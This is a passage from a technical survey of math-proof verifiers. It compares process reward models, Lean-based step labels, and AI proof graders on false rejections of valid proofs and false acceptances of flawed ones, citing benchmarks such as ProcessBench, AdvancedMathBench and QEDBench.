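A verifier that reasons can also take too much compute to use in search, where a PRM may score hundreds of partial solutions per problem. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* that such a verifier often needs several times as much compute as the model that wrote the solution.

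### ProcessBench in 2026

ProcessBench is no longer much use for comparing the best verifiers. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) prompted four commercial models to label every step. Claude Sonnet 5 had an average F1 of 84.9, Claude Fable 5.1 84.7, Claude Opus 5 84.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 79.8. A Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on PRM800K, scored 83.0. In 2024, o1-mini had scored 87.9 with a different prompt.

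On Hard2Verify, the 4-billion-parameter model checks mathematics less well than the four commercial models, averaging 63.1% on correct and wrong responses while they range from 81.0% to 86.0%. All the strong verifiers may score similarly on ProcessBench because of errors in its labels, which Zheng and colleagues consider most likely on Olympiad problems, or because of differences over how much justification a step needs. These results are again F1 scores, so we can't tell from them whether today's models still reject correct OlympiadBench solutions as often as GPT-4o did.

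The benchmark still separates small PRMs. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) averaged 27.7. Labels can also matter more than doubling a model's size. Before training as verifiers, the Qwen3 models in *LeanPRM* scored 74.3 with 4 billion parameters and 79.5 with 8 billion. Training the smaller model on PRM800K added 8.7 points, while doubling the size added 5.2.

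### Labels from a proof checker

A formal proof checker accepts a valid step whether or not it is conventional, provided that someone has written the step in the checker's language. For example, it accepts completing the square as readily as taking a derivative. Its labels should therefore be free of bias against unconventional steps, and producing them doesn't require a larger model as a judge.

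Kamoi and colleagues built 40,000 step labels by using the programs Z3 and Isabelle to check each step of solutions written in formal notation. Small Llama and Qwen models wrote the solutions, which were for logic puzzles and grade-school problems. For the step "A, and A implies B, therefore B", Z3 searches for a case in which A holds, A implies B, and B is false, and finds none, so the step is correct. Half the steps in the finished dataset are wrong.

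The team then trained PRMs on these labels and tested them on ordinary written solutions. They measured the probability that a random correct step scores higher than a random wrong one, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. For a PRM based on Qwen 2.5 7B, this probability rose from 76.2% to 84.0% on OlympiadBench, and from 75.9% to 85.8% on average across ProcessBench. The training data contained no Olympiad mathematics, so the gain can't have come from familiarity with Olympiad methods. But the baseline was the same language model before any PRM training. To show that the accuracy of the labels mattered, the team would need to compare against a PRM trained on the same solutions with noisier labels. The measure also doesn't show whether the scores of correct steps rose or those of wrong steps fell.

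One of the team's own examples shows a new kind of false rejection. A solution reaches x < 245/45 and rounds the bound to 5.44. Because x is an integer, the rounding changes nothing. The untrained model gave the step 1.00, but the formally trained PRM gave it 0.68. The lower score would still pass a cut-off of 0.5, but under the minimum rule the whole solution could score no higher than 0.68.

*LeanPRM* uses a formal checker to label proofs written in ordinary language. Claude models wrote each step twice, once in prose and once in the proof language Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version worked. If a Lean step failed, a second model decided whether the error was in the mathematics or only in the code. If it was in the mathematics, the prose step and every step after it got a negative label. The resulting dataset has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 step labels.

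This process produces very reliable positive labels but unreliable negative ones. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read a sample of proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The team traced much of the disagreement to code failures, such as asking Lean's automation to close a gap it couldn't, and removed all proofs of that type. In each of the two largest remaining groups, Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. The team agrees that these are mostly correct steps whose Lean versions failed. Even a checker with no stylistic bias can therefore produce labels that reject valid steps when the translation into its language fails. Steps that are natural in prose but awkward in Lean would be wrongly rejected most often.

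One example in the paper is a proof that any 1,985 distinct natural numbers with no prime factor above 25 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. There are nine such primes, so there are 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents. The fifth step uses the fact that while more than 512 numbers remain, two of them share a pattern and can be set aside as a pair. Repeating this yields at least (n − 512)/2 pairs from n numbers. Lean rejected the formal version, and the dataset labels the step an unjustified assumption. A verifier trained on such data also flags the step, which the paper counts as a success.

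But the step looks sound as written, since it only applies the pigeonhole principle repeatedly. The actual error is in the sixth step, which replaces the pairs with the square roots of their products and assumes there are as many roots as pairs. Two pairs can share a root, since 1 · 36 and 4 · 9 both equal 6². Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol marked the sixth step as the first error, which is wrong according to the dataset's labels.

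The effect on trained verifiers is mixed. With the same 4-billion-parameter model and the same amount of training, the verifier trained on Lean labels scored higher than the one trained on PRM800K on Hard2Verify (72.8% vs. 63.1%) but lower on ProcessBench (F1 of 74.9 vs. 83.0). Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that the ProcessBench deficit comes from a stricter convention, which counts a true but unjustified step as an error. In a longer training run, the number of flags before ProcessBench's first marked error rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379. The last two counts appear to come from training on the unfiltered data, which includes many code failures, so wrong negative labels could explain the rise as well as the stricter convention does. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also changed the style of the training proofs along with the labels, and say they can't tell how much each contributed.

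### What belongs to the labels and what to the verifier

Data bias accounts for nearly all the false rejections by the Qwen team's Monte Carlo PRM, since relabeling the same solutions cut the rate from 58.7% to 2.9%. But the relabeling depended on a much larger judge model, and the attempt to clean labels without one did not change acceptance on OlympiadBench.

The verifier's capability matters most when a developer wants both few false rejections and few missed errors. Among the 7-billion-parameter PRMs above, one accepts 97.1% of correct solutions but locates only 24.7% of errors, and another locates 55.7% of errors but accepts only 85.5% of correct solutions. None comes near o1-mini on both measures, which accepts 95.6% of correct solutions and locates 80.2% of errors. Better labels can bring a small PRM much closer to doing both well, but the experiments so far don't show how close it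 could get with perfect labels.

The few remaining rejections would be worth reading one by one. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the judge's labels rejected about 10 correct solutions and o1-mini rejected about 15. The published results don't show whether both models rejected the same solutions. If they did, either those solutions contain steps that are hard for any of these models to verify, or the annotators missed an error.

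## Valid proofs that AI graders reject

Proof problems often have no final answer that could show a rejected solution was right. The graders researchers use for proofs are much stronger than the PRMs above, but most are general language models prompted to judge a whole proof, so their mistakes are little evidence about the step labels that PRMs learn from. The mistakes are more useful for learning what leads a capable grader to reject valid work, which could be an unusual method, an omitted routine step, or a convention that differs from the grader's.

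### Conventions that research proofs leave unstated

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested graders on 21 AI-written proofs from FirstProof, a challenge of research-level problems. Experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. Sun's own grader is an agent built on GPT-5.4 that splits a proof into steps and tries to write out each one in more detail. It marks a step as verified only if every outside theorem it uses has a proof or a precise source, and as flawed only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference. Otherwise the step stays open. The agent accepts a proof once it has verified every step. It rejects a proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress for five consecutive rounds.

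The table gives averages over three runs. To catch an invalid proof, a grader also had to identify a faulty step.

| Grader | Valid proofs passed (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, whole proof, strict prompt | 7.33 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 |

The agent caught all 10 invalid proofs but rejected 3 of the 11 valid ones. The simpler sentence-by-sentence grader rejected only 2 valid proofs but accepted 1 invalid one, so both graders got 18 of 21 right. With so few proofs, these differences mean little. Even if the proofs were a random sample, the agent's results would be compatible with a true acceptance rate for valid proofs anywhere from 39% to 94%, and a true detection rate for invalid proofs as low as 69%.

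The agent's three false rejections involve two problems. One concerns a subgroup of a semisimple Lie group. Specialists in this area assume that such groups are linear, meaning that their elements can be represented as matrices, but the general definition does not require this. The agent did not add the assumption, and without it the proof has a gap. In the other problem, two proofs invert the diagonal entries of a positive semidefinite matrix. Those entries can be zero in general, but experts assume that they are positive for the matrices in this field.

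These objections are about conventions, and the agent could have raised them even against a proof by the most familiar method. They are partly fair, because a reader from another field couldn't tell from the text that the assumptions hold. Sun calls them "pedantic hyper-rigor" but concedes that they expose ambiguities in the benchmark. When Sun supplied the linearity assumption and a reference solution, the agent passed the Lie group proof.

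The baseline graders also rejected valid proofs, some for nonexistent gaps and others for unexplained standard notation. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when prompted to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that its training included material about these public problems. If so, it may have accepted the valid proofs because they matched solutions in its training data, which wouldn't help it grade a proof that uses a new method.

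### Omitted steps and equivalent definitions

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a larger set of false rejections in *AdvancedMathBench*. Their experts checked 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, and the team then sorted two graders' false rejections by type.

Over-strict penalization means rejecting a valid proof because it omits a conventional step, uses an equivalent boundary convention or has a harmless flaw in presentation. In one example, a grader rejects a stability argument for using a standard linear approximation without rederiving it. Interpretation mismatch means adopting one reading of an object or convention and rejecting an equivalent one. For example, a grader rejects a valid proof that builds the Borel sets from closed intervals, using complements and countable unions, because it doesn't start from open intervals. Both constructions give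 the same sets, because (a, b) is the union of the closed intervals [a + 1/n, b − 1/n], and [a, b] is the intersection of the open intervals (a − 1/n, b + 1/n).

GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it penalized too strictly and none because of an interpretation mismatch. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model, rejected only 17, of which 12 were cases of over-strict penalization and 5 were interpretation mismatches. Much simpler graders also reject answers that use unfamiliar conventions. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. These correct answers were most often rejected because of their language, formatting or notation.

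The taxonomy has no category for unusual methods, but some of the 94 rejections may involve them. Suppose a proof states without comment that x + 1/x = (√x − 1/√x)² + 2, and the grader rejects it as an unjustified leap. That rejection would count as over-strict, even if the grader would have accepted an equally brief step in a calculus proof. Kong and colleagues instructed graders to accept other valid methods, including different lemmas and correct shortcuts, but also to judge conservatively when a step is plausible but under-justified. A correct shortcut can fit that description too.

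The next table shows how six models did on the full set, without reference solutions.

| Grader | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 4.8% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary proofs, because the researchers favoured proofs on which repeated verdicts by the Intern model disagreed. The scoring also counts a proof as valid only if experts found no error in it, however small. The false rejections are therefore hard to excuse, but some of the false acceptances are minor, such as accepting a proof whose only fault is a reference to the wrong earlier step.

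On 31 doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5 was the best of 11 models at writing proofs, yet it rejected 47% of other models' valid proofs. The weakest prover, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 4%, so inability to do the mathematics doesn't easily explain the differences between models. Better provers were clearly better at catching invalid proofs. They also tended to reject more valid ones, but with so few models this could be due to chance (the correlation between proving ability and acceptance of valid proofs was −0.49). GPT-5.5 seems to reject proofs for leaving out justification that the experts don't require, and a stronger model might do the same.

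### Too few valid proofs in the training data

Kong and colleagues also trained a grader, starting from the Intern model, and tested it on 94 proofs held out from training. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Version of the grader | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.9% | 48.4% |
| Trained to match the experts' verdicts and reasons | 33.9% | 27.9% |
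| More expert-labelled proofs, mostly invalid | 43.2% | 20.2% |
| About 1,200 additional valid proofs | 18.6% | 23.0% |
| Accepts only if eight separate passes all accept | 20.6% | 15.0% |

Adding difficult proofs, most of which contained errors, to the grader's training data made it more likely to reject valid proofs. Adding valid proofs then cut false rejections by more than half, while false acceptances rose by less than three points. The base model stayed the same and the grader did not become much more lenient, so the false rejections look like a result of bias in the training data.

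The additional valid proofs may not have helped the new grader much with unusual mathematics, though. Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs as the experts suggested, then kept the repaired proofs that strong graders such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro approved. Both reject about a fifth of valid proofs, so the filter probably removed some of the proofs that would have helped the new grader most.

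The last row suggests that the remaining false rejections fall largely on the same valid proofs in each pass. If each pass rejected 18.6% of valid proofs independently, only 19% would survive all eight passes, but 79% did. A majority vote would therefore not correct most of these rejections.

### Solvers who disprove the question

A grader can also penalize a correct response because the problem asks for a proof of a false statement. In *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), experts and seven AI graders scored more than 1,300 proofs by five models on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the 272 university-level problems asks for a proof of an "if and only if" statement about minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the least total edge weight. One direction of the statement is false, and some solvers gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 recognized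 that the counterexample was valid but scored the response 0.75 because the solver had refuted the statement instead of proving it. Gemini 3.0 Pro deducted 0.1 for a similar reason, but 0.9 counts as a pass in this benchmark, so only DeepSeek-V3 rejected the response.

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that x + 1/x > 2 for every positive x. The claim fails at x = 1, and a solver should say so. A grader that deducts marks for this answer penalizes the solver for departing from the instructions, even if every step is routine and fully explained. The same tendency can also lead a grader to accept an invalid proof. GPT-5.2 Pro gave 0.9 to a supposed proof of a false statement in abstract algebra, while the experts gave it 0.

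Gonzalez and colleagues present these as examples and don't report how often they occur. Different grading instructions might prevent the problem. Under the judging prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a model gets 2 points for explicitly saying that the statement is false. However, that judge only checks whether the model noticed the falsehood and does not assess the proof.

Over the whole benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest false rejection rate of the seven graders, failing 12.3% of the proofs that experts had passed. The rate rose to 16.1% when the researchers switched to a rubric that penalizes advanced theorems used without derivation. The experts had graded under a rubric that allows standard theorems, so some of the additional rejections are probably valid proofs whose methods go beyond the course. In those cases, the grader was following instructions when it penalized the method.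 The change hardly affected GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under one rubric and 0.67 under the other.

In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts accepted implicit steps in standard integrals and the models did not. They also suspect that the AI graders marked down correct algorithms that depart from familiar templates, but did not test either explanation.

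The experts' grades can also depend on convention. On one graph problem they gave several proofs only 0.25 for assuming that the graph was finite, although many textbooks assume this throughout. They were instructed to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever its method, but Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they may still have undercounted valid non-standard proofs.

### Flawed proofs that pass

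False acceptances are a good reason to make graders strict. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 flawed proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and it accepted seven. Neither taking a majority vote over five judgments nor adding a correct solution to the prompt solved the problem. The test can't measure false rejections because the set contained no valid proofs.

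A grader that accepts 7 of 48 wrong proofs has an error rate of about 15% on wrong proofs. If only one proof in a hundred is correct, that grader accepts about 14 wrong proofs for every right one. A developer searching for rare correct proofs may reasonably choose a stricter grader, even if it rejects some valid ones.

The prompt alone can change how strict a grader is. Mahdavi and colleagues gave the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model different prompts for judging 204 competition proofs. With a general prompt, it accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a prompt designed for proofs, it accepted 87.1% of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Training data and capability can't explain the extra false rejections, since the model and the proofs were the same. In a separate test, the researchers had graders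 judge each step and accept a proof only if every step passed. This made the accepted proofs more likely to be correct, but the graders also rejected many more correct proofs.

*Checking the Checkers* summarizes the two error rates in one number:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones, has a J of 0.59. Another verifier in the survey, a language model tested on MATH problems, rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. If the errors are random, a policy should in theory learn at a rate proportional to J, which would make AceMath the slightly better training signal despite its many false rejections. In theory the two kinds of error are also interchangeable, but in experiments on code, false acceptances did more damage than false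 rejections at the same J.

A grader that systematically rejects an unusual method may barely lower J. Suppose 1% of correct solutions complete the square and the grader rejects all of them. This lowers J by only 0.01, but the policy never gets a reward for completing the square.

### Whether a reference solution narrows what graders accept

Many developers give graders a reference solution or a marking scheme. This could disadvantage proofs that use other methods, because the grader may compare a proof with the reference instead of checking whether it is correct. If the reference finds the minimum of x + 1/x by calculus, a proof that completes the square shares almost no lines with it. Kong and colleagues give their trained grader a reference where one is available, but warn it that other solutions may also be valid.

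Mahdavi and colleagues' results show little sign of a general penalty. They trained a grader without marking schemes, then tested it on the competition proofs both with and without schemes. It accepted 95.1% of correct proofs with a scheme and 94.6% without. The untrained model accepted about 99.9% either way. But the researchers did not sort the proofs by method, and Gemini models wrote most of the correct ones. If one correct proof in 20 used a different method from the scheme, and the scheme made the grader reject a fifth of those, overall acceptance would fall by only one percentage point.

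A direct test would have a grader judge the same valid proof without a reference, with a reference that uses the same method, and with one that uses a different method. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable material for this test. It groups human solutions to 382 competition problems by technique, then prompts models to solve each problem with a specified technique, so one model could supply several correct proofs of the same result.

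Their correctness check could remove some of the most interesting cases, though. A proof passes only if a language model finds that each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact, so a proof that relies on a little-known fact might fail. Petrov and colleagues compared the check with GPT-5.4's judgments on 200 solutions and resolved the disagreements by hand. They estimated the check's accuracy at 93.5%, but that figure doesn't show whether the errors occur in proofs that use rare techniques.

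### Checking the grader's objections

Before rejecting a proof, Sun's agent re-examines the flaw it has found and withdraws the objection if the problem is only wording or an unstated convention. In the run that eventually passed the Lie group proof, it withdrew two objections that had arisen because the proof differed from published work. Neither showed an error in the proof's own argument. In one case, the agent had marked a series expansion as flawed because it had found the expansion online in another form. In the other, it had cited a theorem about one construction of the signature, a topological invariant, but the proof used a different construction.

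These two cases show how a second check can keep a grader from rejecting an unfamiliar argument, but it is unclear how often this happens. The sentence-by-sentence grader used the same check, and Sun did not test either grader without it.

A grader can also reject a flawed proof for a bad reason. Sun shortened one of the flawed proofs to isolate its main error and ran the agent on it ten times. The agent withheld approval nine times, but when it called the step flawed, it argued that the step contradicted earlier statements. The step was part of a proof by contradiction, where reaching a contradiction is the goal. The same reasoning would lead the agent to reject a valid proof by contradiction.

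Kong and colleagues check a grader's reasons as well as its verdicts: another model compares the grader's objections with the experts' notes. Across 11 graders, the share of invalid proofs caught was 12.3 points lower on average when the reasons also had to match. When the team rewarded its own grader for matching reasons as well as verdicts, it caught more invalid proofs (72.1% against 67.3%), but its false rejection rate barely changed (33.9% against 34.5%). This is expected because the experts' notes on a valid proof list no errors. Any objection to such a proof is wrong, so checking the reason adds nothing to checking the verdict.

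A grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) requires the grader to classify each flaw in a proof as either a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the support is incomplete. If the grader finds a gap, it explains the gap, assumes that the step's conclusion is true and continues checking. One missing routine step then doesn't count against everything after it, though the grader still has to decide how much to deduct for the gap itself.

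Asking more models to confirm an objection may not help much. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the errors of nine frontier judges overlap so much that their nine votes carry about as much information as two independent ones. If the judges share a convention, they will probably reject the same valid proofs.

### What formal proof checkers can settle

Formal proof checkers such as Lean accept any valid step, conventional or not, but they also require every assumption to be stated. A theorem that x + 1/x ≥ 2 must include the condition that x is positive, since the inequality fails at x = −1. Likewise, anyone formalizing the Lie group problem would have to decide before writing the proof whether to assume linearity.

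In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to referee line by line. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematician Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his computer checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version. A human or AI grader might have reacted quite differently to the two versions, but Lean checks both by the same rules.

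Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the intended problem. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit that produced 4,833 findings across five formal benchmarks. Some formal statements were vacuous, which makes false acceptances possible. Others were impossible to prove, so even a solver with a correct informal solution would fail. Gonzalez and colleagues considered using Lean for QEDBench but chose human graders because they were concerned that models might prove a weaker or different statement, and that the benchmark would measure skill at writing Lean.

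Translating steps into a formal language can also cause false rejections, as when *LeanPRM* labelled sound steps wrong because the Lean code failed. This problem may be worse for unusual mathematics, since formal checking depends on libraries that people build by hand. Anyone whose proof uses a theory missing from the library must formalize that theory first. Outside mathematics and programming, there is often no formal language for stating the claim. In medicine and open-ended writing, developers rely on rubrics and language-model judges, which can apply the wrong criteria or reach the wrong verdict.
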